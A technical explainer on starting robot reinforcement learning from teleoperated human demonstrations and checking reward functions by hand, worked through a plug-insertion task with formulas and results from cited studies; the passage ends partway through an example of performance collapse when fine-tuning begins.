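# Starting reinforcement learning from human demonstrations, and reviewing reward functions by hand

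## Policies, rewards and where human knowledge enters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to control something by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function assigns a number to what happened, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. People have to write the reward function, but they don't have to specify the correct action for every situation. On a physical robot, they usually also have to help the agent through the long early period when it receives no reward.

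Engineers therefore put human knowledge into such a system at two points. They record demonstrations to give the agent a competent start, often through teleoperation (a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer logs observations and commands). They also check the reward function by hand, before and during training, because training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not the engineers intended it. Researchers mostly write about these two practices separately, but the practices depend on each other, as a small industrial task shows.

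### Inserting a plug

A robot arm holds an electrical plug and has to push it into a socket. In *Event2Reward* (2026), each attempt, called an episode, starts with the plug already in the gripper and lasts at most 190 time steps. A human operator counts it as a success only if the plug ends up fully seated. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, worked on much the same problem with a USB plug and two more awkward industrial connectors. Misjudging the socket's position by a millimetre can make the robot fail consistently, and once the plug touches the socket, the arm has to press to overcome friction.

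The state describes the situation at one time step. In one of Schoettler and colleagues' set-ups, it is the gripper's position and the vertical force acting on it; in another, it is a small greyscale camera image. An action is a short movement of the gripper from its current position, and the robot takes up to ten actions a second. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to its actions.

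For the USB plug, the computer can detect whether the connection is live, so the reward function simply returns 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, which the agent receives only for the outcome. It closely matches the task metric, the designer's own measure of success, which here is the share of attempts that end with a working connection.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms also apply a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a plug that goes live at step 60 adds about 0.55 to the return, and one that goes live at the very end of the 190 steps adds about 0.15, so quick insertion scores better than slow insertion. Since starting positions vary and sensors are noisy, the same policy produces different returns on different attempts. Training aims at the average, the expected return:

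$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, H is the last step, and E is the average over the episodes that π produces.

Many algorithms train a second network as well, the critic, which estimates the return to be expected from a state or from a particular action in that state. The estimate for an action *a* in a state *s* is its Q-value, and Q-values obey a recursive rule:

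$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available one step later. This rule spreads the value of a reward back to the steps that led to it. After a first successful insertion, the critic learns that the final push is valuable, then that the position just above the socket is nearly as valuable, then that moving towards that position has some value too. The policy shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly.

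### When the first reward never comes

All of that depends on a first success. Suppose that random motion seats the plug once in 100,000 episodes (an invented figure, but a plausible one for a task with millimetre tolerances). At ten actions a second, a full episode lasts 19 seconds, so the robot would need about 22 days on average to get its first reward, not counting the time to reset the arm. If the engineers stop it after a thousand episodes, or more than five hours, there is a 99% chance that every reward in the log is zero. The critic then correctly predicts zero everywhere, no action is rated above any other, and training does not move the policy towards the socket.

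This is the exploration problem, and Smart and Kaelbling (2002) measured it on tasks much easier than the plug in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*. They simulated a wheeled robot that steered at random and timed how long it took to first reach a reward. In a ten-metre corridor, where the walls help guide the robot, the fastest time was slightly over two hours. In open space, the robot started three metres from its goal, pointing straight at it, with no obstacles in the way. There, 18.7% of runs reached the goal within a week of simulated time, and those runs took six and a half hours on average, which was longer than the real robot's battery lasted. When a person drove the robot with a joystick first, training took about two hours in total on each task.

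One remedy is to use a shaped reward, which also rewards things that ought to lead to the outcome, such as moving closer to the socket, so that the agent gets useful feedback long before it succeeds. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017) compares sparse and shaped rewards for inserting a simulated plug. The sparse version gives +10 when the plug is within a small tolerance of its final position and ends the episode there. The shaped version has one term for lining the plug up with the opening and another for pushing it in, with an offset so that the reward keeps rising throughout an insertion.

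Researchers still shape rewards this way. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports a policy trained entirely in simulation, with no real-world demonstrations, on an engineered reward that coordinates alignment and insertion. The policy trained on one hexagonal part and succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight new insertion tasks in the real world. So demonstrations are not essential, at least where a good enough simulator exists and failed attempts use only computer time.

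The other remedy is to change the starting policy and keep the same reward. If that policy seats the plug in one attempt out of twenty, the robot can expect its first reward within about six minutes and around fifty successes in a thousand episodes. Such a policy usually comes from behaviour cloning, which is supervised training to reproduce a demonstrator's actions.

Schoettler and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much each remedy helps on real connectors, although they tested each trained policy only 25 times. On a connector with several pins, reinforcement learning from a hand-shaped reward alone succeeded 16% of the time. With camera images and a reward based on similarity to a picture of the finished job, a standard algorithm reached 12%, or 52% when joystick demonstrations were added. On the hardest connector, the same three methods reached 0%, 0% and 20%. Demonstrations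 helped but did not come close to solving the task. The best results, 100% on both connectors when the robot knew the socket's exact position, came from adding a learned correction to a simple hand-written controller, which puts human knowledge in the policy rather than the reward.

How demonstrations are used in training can make a large difference. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a real arm to insert a plug, using a success-or-failure reward that a person entered by hand. SERL, an existing system that mixes stored demonstrations into the training data, succeeded in 0 of 50 attempts after eight minutes of training with 20 demonstrations. Their own system used a single demonstration and, during training, steered the arm back towards the demonstrated path whenever it strayed. It succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts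 with the steering switched off for the test. Eight minutes is short and the starting position never varied, so SERL might well have caught up with more time.

### Sutton and Barto's advice

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports advice from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is the standard introduction to reinforcement learning. They advise designers to use the reward to measure the outcome they want, and to put knowledge about effective behaviour into the initial policy or the initial value function (the critic's first estimates) instead of the reward. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence has nearly the same rule about measuring outcomes.

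The reason for the advice is that an agent trained on a shaped reward maximises the total, hints included, and the policy with the highest total may not do the job best. Knox and colleagues point to a driving reward with a penalty for changing lanes. Staying in lane is usually sensible, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. They also warn that shaping can speed up learning, and so look like an improvement, while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. Some shaping methods are proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but designers often add hints without using one.

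Designers mostly ignore the advice. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 used shaping. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe that designers rarely use sparse rewards because agents find them hard to learn from. They add in a footnote that Sutton and Barto break their own rule in the same textbook by giving one agent a bonus for exploring. The advice is sound about what a reward is for, but on its own it doesn't help an engineer whose robot keeps getting a reward of zero.

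A competent start is what makes the advice affordable. Once the starting policy succeeds now and then, the engineer can drop the hints and go back to the short reward, and a short reward is much easier for a person to check. The plug shows how much easier. For the sparse reward, a reviewer has to ask whether a live connection really means that the job is done, and whether anything important is missing. (Something is: a robot that cracks the socket while making the connection still earns its 1.) Here, for comparison, is the shaped reward that Schoettler and colleagues print for the same family of tasks:

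$$r_t = -\alpha \,\lVert x_t - x^* \rVert_1 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{\lVert x_t - x^* \rVert_2 + \varepsilon} \;-\; \varphi f_z$$

Here x_t is the gripper's position, x* is the target position, f_z is the vertical force, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weights are α = 100, β = 0.002 and φ = 0.1. Once a distance measurement indicates that the plug is in, the sign of the force term flips so that pressing down earns reward. A reviewer now has to check two measures of distance, three weights, a constant whose value isn't stated, and a sign change that depends on a sensor.

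The first term's penalty shrinks as the plug approaches the target, as it should. The second term, as printed, has a minus sign that makes it a penalty that grows as the plug gets closer. Suppose positions are in metres, the whole error is along one axis and ε is small enough to ignore. At 10 millimetres from the target, the two penalties are 1 and 0.2, for a total of 1.2. At 1 millimetre, they are 0.1 and 2, for a total of 2.1, so the robot scores worse for getting closer. This may be a misprint, and the reward for pressing down after insertion may outweigh it. But a reader can miss the minus sign even after several readings, and the sparse reward doesn't contain one.

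A sparse reward has fewer terms, which leaves fewer places for a mistake and fewer openings for reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. It can still be misspecified, meaning that its best policy is not what the designer intended. It also still needs a reliable way to detect success, which in the 2026 plug experiments meant a person watching.

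### From pole balancing to deep learning

In the 1970s, factory engineers began trying to program assembly robots by showing them the task, mainly to avoid writing out the motions by hand. Schaal (1996), in *Learning From Demonstration*, studied how demonstrations could help reinforcement learning, and tried using them to prime the learner's policy, its value function, and its model of the physics.

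Schaal's results were mixed. In one simulated task, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly had to swing it back and forth until it stood upright. A policy primed with five successful demonstrations could swing the pendulum up from the first trial, but it took as long as a learner starting from nothing to learn to balance the pendulum at the top. Schaal's explanation was that the value function becomes accurate only after the learner has explored nearly all the possible states, and five good demonstrations visit few of them.

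Demonstrations helped him more when he used them to learn the physics. A real robot arm needed 10 to 20 trials to learn to balance a pole from scratch, but only one after its cameras had recorded a person balancing a pole for 30 seconds. The robot used the recording to learn how the pole falls and computed its own policy from that, rather than copying the person's movements. Atkeson and Schaal (1997) reached a similar conclusion in *Robot learning from demonstration*. When they tried the pendulum swing-up on a real arm, mimicking the human motion was not enough to do the task, but planning with a learned model and a reward function worked.

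Smart and Kaelbling put human knowledge into the value function instead, the second of the two places that Sutton and Barto recommend. At first a person drove the robot with a joystick while the learning system updated its estimates from the resulting states, actions and rewards. The learned policy then took control. The reward in the corridor was 10 for reaching the end and nothing otherwise; Smart and Kaelbling chose sparse rewards because they are simpler to design. By their own account the driving was sloppy, but this hardly mattered because the system used the runs to locate the reward, not to imitate the driving. Performance dipped just after the learned policy took over, when it began to reach situations that the demonstrations had not covered. In both tasks, though, the final policy did better than every demonstration, and its performance was not significantly different from their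 own best with the joystick.

Deep learning changed the scale of this approach more than its logic. Neural networks replaced earlier function approximators, and camera images could replace a few hand-picked measurements as input. By 2017 researchers were combining demonstrations with sparse rewards on a real robot arm that pushed a flexible clip into place. Two years later, Schoettler and colleagues added a behaviour-cloning term to a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm for their connectors.

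The questions this history leaves open are mostly practical. It is unclear how good a cloned policy has to be before a sparse reward becomes workable, or how much of that policy survives once reinforcement learning starts to change it. It is also unclear how often a person who reads a reward function will catch a flaw like the one in the plug formula, or what helps them catch it. A harder question, which Sutton and Barto's advice does not address, is whether starting from competent human behaviour limits the harm when the reviewer misses a flaw. Such a policy starts far from the strange behaviour that a flawed reward can favour, but whether it stays there depends on later training.

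## From teleoperated demonstrations to a starting policy

Information is lost both when a person records demonstrations and when a network learns to copy them. Some of these gaps become apparent only when reinforcement learning begins.

### Recording a demonstration

Many control devices are consumer goods. An operator can steer a robot arm with a phone, a virtual-reality (VR) controller or a SpaceMouse. A SpaceMouse is a knob that the operator pushes and twists to set the gripper's direction and speed. The operator can also move a leader arm, a second arm with matching joints, and the robot copies its movements. A leader arm costs more and usually suits only one kind of robot. For robot hands with several fingers, operators may wear gloves that track each finger.

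*TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026) turns a phone into a controller. When control begins, the software stores the pose (position and orientation) of both the phone and the gripper. It then measures how far the phone has moved and turned since then, scales the movement if the operator wants finer control, and commands the gripper to make the resulting movement from its own starting pose. VR controllers work in much the same way, usually with a button that the operator releases to reposition a hand without moving the robot.

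In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) recorded two camera images and the arm's position readings at each time step. Each action was a small change in the gripper's pose plus a command to open or close it. In *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation*, Kamat, Rashid and colleagues (2026) had more data to synchronize, because their two arms and two hands have 56 joints in total. Their cameras ran at 30 frames a second, while the computer sent commands 60 times a second and read the arms' positions 120 times a second. The researchers later resampled everything to 30 steps a second. If such streams are misaligned by a few frames, the policy learns to pair each action with the wrong image.

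An accurate recording can still leave out the reason for an action. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, put a block outside the robot's field of view and had operators pick it up with the nearer of two hands. When the operators already knew where the block was, the trained policy chose the correct hand about half the time, no better than chance. When they first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials, although it completed the task in only 60% of them. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) makes the more general point that demonstrations can be consistent from the operator's point of view but look inconsistent in the policy's observations.

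### Delay, practice and filtering

Delay makes operators clumsy because they see the gripper overshoot only after it has happened. They then wait for the picture to catch up and steer back. In Maniformer's simulated test, operators with no added delay took about 13 seconds on average to reach a 2-centimetre target. They took 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds of added delay and about 62 with 800 milliseconds. Below about 100 milliseconds of total delay, further reductions made little difference. Each condition had only ten trials, but the effect is large.

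The recording includes the operator's waiting and steering back, and the policy learns both. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, replacing 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of them with successful runs that contained pauses and detours. The policies smoothed out more than half of the extra jerkiness but kept about 90% of the extra distance. With 80% replaced, the robot took 32.6 seconds to finish, up from 25.3. A filter that checks only for success would have kept all of these demonstrations, since they all succeeded. The team recommends also checking path length, continuity and duration, while keeping any detour the operator made to see something.

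Kamat and colleagues did some of their filtering during recording. Their operators used a foot pedal to save checkpoints and return to the last one after a mistake. Afterwards, the researchers cut any stretch of more than ten seconds in which the hands touched nothing.

Practice also makes operators faster. The Maniformer team followed six operators, whose rates rose from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. Novices tended to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlapped the movements.

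Some tasks are hard to demonstrate with a given device however much the operator practises. With two of the robot hands in *ImMimic* (2025), operators succeeded in at most 30% of their attempts at a hammering task, and policies trained on their successful runs succeeded at most 20% of the time. The operators' success rate can therefore give early warning of a weak policy. Zahlner, Hirschmanner and colleagues, in *Teleoperation System for Teaching Dexterous Manipulation*, found that hard-to-demonstrate tasks can also be a problem for reinforcement learning. They used an infrared camera to track people's hands and control a simulated robot hand. On a fingertip-reaching task, 25 demonstrations cut training from about 2.2 million steps to 1.2 million. On a task that involved turning a block in the hand, 150 demonstrations did not shorten training. They attributed this partly to poor demonstrations,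 since the operators couldn't feel the block, and partly to easier exploration, since the block sometimes started in the right position anyway.

### Guiding the arm by hand

The alternative to teleoperation is kinesthetic teaching, in which a person takes hold of the arm and moves it through the task. In *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022), participants rated teleoperation with a SpaceMouse about twice as laborious as kinesthetic teaching, which also gave smoother and shorter demonstrations. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) likewise found kinesthetic teaching generally the easiest and most efficient method, especially for tasks that need precise alignment.

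The recording contains poses but no commands, because the person, not the robot's controller, was moving the arm. Li and colleagues recovered the commands by resetting the scene and having the robot replay the recorded poses. At each step, they took the difference between the recorded pose and the robot's current pose as the action. This works in free space but fails when the robot has to push, because the pose of a gripper resting on a surface doesn't show how hard the person was pressing.

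One demonstrator gave 100 demonstrations of each task with each method. Used alone, hand guiding led to the best policies for opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down, but not for pressing the top of a sanitiser bottle. Most of the 12 people in the user study said they would choose teleoperation for large-scale data collection, because hand guiding is tiring and every hand-guided demonstration needs a replay. On the drawer and glass tasks, combining a few hand-guided demonstrations with VR ones beat either kind alone by 20% on average.

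Plug insertion needs precise alignment, which favours hand guiding, but it also needs force, which makes hand guiding less suitable. Teleoperation also has difficulties with contact, but a better controller can reduce them. The Maniformer team's experienced operators opened a door in 83% of attempts when the robot tracked their commands rigidly, and in all 30 attempts when it yielded to contact forces.

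### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning treats the recording as a set of questions and answers: given this observation, what did the person do? Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *PIRLNav*, train the policy to make this total penalty as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(o,\,a) \in D} \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\theta}(a \mid o)}$$

θ stands for the network's weights, and D is the set of recorded pairs of an observation o and the action a that the person took. The penalty for a pair rises as the policy gives the demonstrated action a lower probability, from 0.1 at a probability of 90% to 4.6 at 1%. When actions are continuous and the policy predicts a single value with a fixed spread, minimising this objective amounts to minimising the squared error. The objective doesn't include a reward, so cloning can start before anyone has written a reward function.

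The formula also leaves out the consequences of an action. During training, every observation comes from a run that a person controlled. Once the policy is in control, its own mistakes determine what it sees next. If the gripper drifts a few millimetres off the usual path, the policy sees an image that no demonstration contains, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the drift grows. Filtering can make this worse, because if the operator goes back and redoes every mistake, the demonstrations contain no examples of recovering from one.

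Suppose the policy picks a wrong action on 1% of steps. Over 200 steps, slightly more than a full episode of the plug task, the chance of making no errors is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound on the damage, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates as

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim \min\{H,\ \epsilon H^{2}\}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's expected return minus the cloned policy's. H is the number of steps, ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, and ≲ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor. The bound assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state and that the reward at each step is at most one.

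An informal derivation shows where the square in εH² comes from. The probability that the first error happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy never recovers, it loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the two and summing over all t gives the expected loss, which is about 19 of 200 steps at an error rate of 0.1%. Doubling the episode to 400 steps raises the loss to about 71, nearly four times as much, because there are twice as many chances to go wrong and each error ruins about twice as many steps. At a 1% error rate over 200 steps, the sum gives a loss of about 114, but εH² is 400, which is uninformative because only 200 units are available to lose.

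These are worst cases. A plug that lands a millimetre off may still be in a position the policy can handle, and then the error adds a second or two instead of ruining the attempt. But the square can't be removed from the general result. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) derives a version for discounted rewards, in which 1/(1 − γ) replaces H (when γ is 0.99, this is 100 steps), and gives an example where the quadratic growth occurs. Having a person correct the policy as it runs does no better than cloning in the worst case, though it may well help in ordinary cases.

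### Two right answers

If a post stands between the gripper and the socket, half of the demonstrations might pass 5 centimetres to its left and half 5 centimetres to its right. A policy that minimises squared error will predict the average and drive the gripper straight into the post, because the average squared error is 25 square centimetres for going straight and 50 for always going left.

Real data contains many such choices. Kamat and colleagues told their operators what to achieve but not how, and the same small group stacked blocks and arranged dominoes in visibly different ways.

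A diffusion policy avoids the averaging by learning to generate actions instead of predicting one best value. Li and colleagues use this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{MSE}\left(\epsilon^{k},\ \epsilon_{\theta}(s,\ a + \epsilon^{k},\ k)\right)$$

Training adds random noise ε^k to a demonstrated action *a*, where k indicates the noise level, and the network ε_θ learns to estimate that noise. (This ε is unrelated to the error rate above.) To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in small steps. Depending on the random starting point, it ends up at the left-hand or right-hand route, and rarely in between, because no demonstrated action is there.

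The policy could still choose left at one step and right at the next. Action chunking addresses this by predicting a short sequence of actions at once. Li and colleagues' policy predicts 16 actions and carries out the first eight before using a new observation. This cuts the number of decisions in an episode from 200 to 25. If each decision had a 1% chance of error, the chance of an episode without errors would rise from 13% to 78%. The real gain is smaller, because eight actions are harder to get right than one. The robot also can't react to anything new until it has carried out all eight.

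Kamat and colleagues measured this trade-off on five real two-handed tasks, scoring each trial by how far the robot got through the task. When the policy saw only the current moment, shortening the chunk from 32 steps to eight cut average progress from 34% to 13% and made the robot visibly shaky. When the policy also saw about a second of history, the eight-step chunk did better, averaging 77% against 49% for the 32-step chunk. The history apparently kept the policy on one course of action, as the long chunk had done before.

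### Why the best imitator may be a poor start

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that the cloned policy that succeeds most often may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by trying its actions and keeping those that work, so it can't reinforce an action the policy never tries.

Suppose a plug sometimes sticks, and when it does, the demonstrator wiggles it 10% of the time and presses straight down the rest. If the plug sticks five times in the recordings, there is a 59% chance that none of them shows a wiggle. In that case, a policy that copies the observed frequencies will never wiggle the plug, even if wiggling is what frees it. A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but if the probability is tiny, the policy is still unlikely to try the action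 in only a hundred practice runs.

Wagenmaker and colleagues call the missing property demonstrator action coverage. A policy π has it if, for some constant κ above zero,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \ \ge\ \kappa\, \pi^{\beta}(a \mid s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

where π^β is the demonstrator's policy. The smaller κ is, the more samples it takes before a useful action turns up. They prove that ordinary cloning can fail this condition, and that in some tasks no amount of practice with the cloned policy will then reach the demonstrator's level.

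Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere would restore coverage but make the policy worse in states where the right action is well known. The remedy is to add noise only where the demonstrations leave the right action uncertain. When states and actions are countable, the probability of an action becomes (times seen + 1) / (visits to the state + number of possible actions). If the demonstrator pressed on all five visits to a state, the wiggle gets a probability of 1/7, or about 14%. After 500 visits with 50 wiggles, it gets 51/502, which is almost exactly the demonstrator's 10%. Mixing a small share of this policy into the ordinary clone provably provides coverage while keeping the same performance guarantee.

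Robots don't have countable states, so the practical method estimates the doubt from disagreement between networks:

1. Make many altered copies of the demonstration data, each by drawing examples at random with replacement.
2. Train a simple network on each copy to predict the action from the state.
3. In each state, measure how much the networks' predictions vary.
4. Train a diffusion policy on the original demonstrations, adding random noise to each action in proportion to that variation.
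5. Start reinforcement learning from the resulting policy.

For the robot test, the researchers collected ten teleoperated demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot and trained one policy with each method. Each policy then made 100 practice attempts, and a critic learned from the successes and failures. In the final test, the policy proposed several actions at each step and the robot took the one that the critic rated highest. This is a mild form of reinforcement learning because the cloned network never changes. They repeated the process with picking up a banana, a related task that neither policy had trained on. The table also gives each method's average over 16 simulated kitchen tasks, where the critic learned from 2,000 attempts per task.

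| Task | Ordinary cloning, before and after | Posterior cloning, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Corn in pot (robot) | 3/20 → 5/20 | 7/20 → 13/20 |
| Pick up banana (robot) | 2/20 → 10/20 | 4/20 → 16/20 |
| 16 kitchen tasks (simulated) | 22.2% → 36.3% | 23.5% → 63.4% |

On the corn task, reinforcement learning added 30 percentage points after posterior cloning and 10 after ordinary cloning. With 20 trials behind each figure, the difference between those gains is only about one standard error. The posterior policy also started out better, which makes the gains harder to compare. The simulated tasks are much stronger evidence, because the two policies imitated almost equally well there but finished 27 points apart. The advantage varies, though, and on one simulated assembly task the two methods finished within about two points of each other.

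To narrow down the cause of the improvement, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to gather the critic's data and the other to propose actions in the final test on a simulated lifting task. The success rate was 83% when the ordinary policy gathered the data and the posterior policy proposed the actions, and 29% when the roles were reversed. So with this kind of reinforcement learning, the benefit comes from giving the critic more actions to choose from, not from better practice data.

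### Human and scripted demonstrations

Ramrakhya and colleagues had already found in 2023 that policies which perform equally well after imitation learning can be better or worse starting points for reinforcement learning. Their agent moved through simulated houses looking for an object such as a bed or a plant, and succeeded if it stopped within a metre of one in at most 500 steps. They collected 77,000 human demonstrations, which took about 2,378 hours. Reinforcement learning from scratch with a sparse reward made no progress. With 20,000 demonstrations, behaviour cloning alone reached a 52.0% success rate, and reinforcement learning raised that to 61.9%. Their best policy reached 65.0%.

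The researchers also tried demonstrations that two programs generated without human labor. One program took the shortest path to the nearest target object. The other explored the house systematically until the object came into view, then went straight to it. Policies that started from human demonstrations did better after reinforcement learning than policies that started from either program's, even when the researchers adjusted the amounts of data so that all the cloned policies started out equally good in the training houses.

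The shortest-path result probably has the same explanation as the block outside the robot's view. The shortest-path program has the bed's location, so its demonstrations never show a search. The exploring program does search, but it searches the same way whatever the target is, whereas a person looking for a bed can skip the kitchen.

More human demonstrations gave better final policies, with diminishing returns. Fewer than half of the demonstrations were enough to reach 90% of the best policy's performance. Reinforcement learning also added less when the cloned policy was better to begin with. Ramrakhya and colleagues ruled out the demonstration-augmented policy gradient, which keeps using the demonstrations during reinforcement learning, because the images in the data set alone would have filled more than 2 terabytes of memory.

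### What demonstrations cost now

Paid online workers provided 80,000 demonstrations for an earlier data set for the same navigation task. The work took 2,894 hours and cost $50,000, or about two minutes and 63 cents per demonstration. A physical robot costs more to use because someone has to look after it and reset the scene, but recent projects need far fewer demonstrations.

Rayyan and colleagues used their phone system to collect 120 episodes of a simulated task, putting a banana and an orange on a plate. A deliberately simple policy cloned from these episodes succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. The equipment is cheap but slow to use. Newcomers who controlled a real robot hand with the phone strapped to a wrist averaged 74 seconds for six pick-and-place movements that take a person 23 seconds with their own hands.

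Kamat and colleagues collected most of their data without the robot. Five operators wearing VR headsets handled virtual objects with simulated robot hands and recorded about 1,930 episodes, or 75 hours, in a week. They couldn't break anything, and they could reset a scene quickly. However, headsets limit how long people can work in a day. In the Maniformer team's tests, people felt discomfort after about 19 minutes on average with a headset, compared with 62 minutes at an ordinary screen.

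After training on the simulated data, Kamat and colleagues' policy needed 44 to 121 minutes of real demonstrations for each of the five tasks. It averaged 77% progress, compared with 59% for the same network trained only on the real demonstrations. The simulated hours helped, but the comparison doesn't show that they were a better use of the operators' time than more hours on the real robot, because the second network wasn't given extra real demonstrations to make up for the missing simulated data. The real objects also closely resembled the simulated ones.

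Both projects tested imitation without reinforcement learning, so their results show how little engineers now need to train a competent clone, but not how well such a clone works as a starting policy. Kamat and colleagues suggest using theirs to start reinforcement learning in simulation, where more practice takes computing time instead of operators' hours.

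## Fine-tuning the cloned policy with reinforcement learning

The most direct way to use a cloned policy is to copy its weights into a reinforcement learner and continue training. The objective then changes from matching the demonstrator to earning reward, and the new objective doesn't penalize the network for losing what it learned from the demonstrations. Robots trained this way often get much worse before they get better, and some never recover.

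### The demonstration-augmented policy gradient

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated hand with 24 joints on four tasks: moving a ball to a target, turning a pen in the fingers, unlatching and opening a door, and driving in a nail with a hammer. They used 25 successful demonstrations of each task. For three of the tasks, people recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality with a headset and a glove that tracked their fingers. People found it hard to turn the pen without feeling it, so those demonstrations came from an agent already trained on a shaped reward.

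Rajeswaran and colleagues first trained policies to imitate the demonstrations, but these cloned policies usually failed. The hammer policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The demonstrations still showed how to hit the nail, so the researchers kept using them during reinforcement learning.

Their algorithm is a policy gradient, which changes the policy's weights θ directly so that good actions become more probable. It judges an action by its advantage A(s, a), which is the return expected after that action minus the return the policy gets on average from the same state. At iteration k, the direction of the change is

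$$g = \sum_{(s,a)\in D_\pi} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \lambda_0 \lambda_1^{k} \max_{(s',a')\in D_\pi} A(s',a')$$

D_π holds the actions the policy has just tried, and D holds the demonstrations. The term ∇ ln π is the change in the weights that raises an action's probability fastest. The first sum is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and others less likely. The second sum is behaviour cloning, with each demonstrated action weighted by a fraction of the best advantage in the current batch.

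That fraction shrinks over time. The researchers reasoned that the demonstrator's actions are probably better than the policy's at first, but may not be by the end. They set λ₀ to 0.1 and λ₁ to 0.95, so if the best advantage is 2, each demonstrated action starts with a weight of 0.2. If the best advantage stays the same, the weight halves in about 14 iterations and falls to 7% of its starting value after 52. Late in training, the demonstrations have very little influence on the policy beyond having given it its starting point.

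The weights then move by

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{g^{T} F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities. The square root fixes the size of the step at a level set by δ, however large or small g is.

The table gives the simulated robot time, in hours, that each method needed to reach a 90% success rate.

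| Task | Demonstrations, sparse reward | From scratch, shaped reward | From scratch, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move ball | 5.8 | 98 | never learned |
| Hammer nail | 6.1 | 50 | never learned |
| Open door | 4.7 | 16.2 | never learned |
| Turn pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

The method was 3.5 to 29 times faster than training with a shaped reward and no demonstrations. The largest gain was for the pen, but its 3.3 hours exclude the time spent training the agent that supplied the demonstrations. On the tasks that people demonstrated, the largest gain was 17-fold, for the ball (the figure in the paper's text is almost 30-fold, which doesn't match its table).

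The nominally sparse reward for the door task could also give a policy partial credit long before the door was fully open. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in a footnote to *AWAC* that it gave 8 once the door had opened by 1 radian, another 2 at 1.2 radians and another 10 at 1.35, minus a small penalty for the remaining distance. They instead used a reward of 1 for an open door and 0 otherwise, which they describe as substantially harder.

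Rajeswaran and colleagues also noticed that policies trained from scratch on the shaped reward held the hammer oddly and bent the wrist unnaturally to unlatch the door, and that the ball policy coped badly when the ball's size or mass changed. Policies that started from demonstrations moved in a more human way and coped better with such changes. This suggests that the starting policy can influence which of several rewarding behaviours training produces. However, the two groups also had different rewards, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the demonstrations.

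### Why performance collapses at the handover

Rajeswaran and colleagues' method is on-policy, meaning it uses each batch of practice for one update and then discards it. Off-policy methods store past attempts in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Nair and colleagues found on-policy methods about ten times slower on a simulated running task, a delay that would be hard to accommodate on a real robot. But off-policy methods depend heavily on the critic, and behaviour cloning doesn't produce one. Reinforcement learning therefore starts by updating a competent policy using a critic with random weights.

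An invented example with the plug shows what one update can do. The plug is just above the socket, and the policy can press down or slide sideways. The clone presses 90% of the time. Pressing is better, with a true value of 0.55 against 0.30 for sliding, but the untrained critic happens to output 0.02 for pressing and 0.05 for sliding.

1. The learner works out what the critic expects from the policy on average: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.023.
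2. It subtracts this from each action's estimate. Pressing gets an advantage of −0.003 and sliding gets +0.027. The true advantages are +0.025 and −0.225, so both signs are wrong.
3. The update makes sliding more likely. The numbers are tiny, but that offers little protection, because many learners rescale their steps, as the square root does in the formula above.
4. Suppose the policy now presses only 70% of the time. If insertion takes five correct choices in a row, the success rate drops from 59% to 17%.

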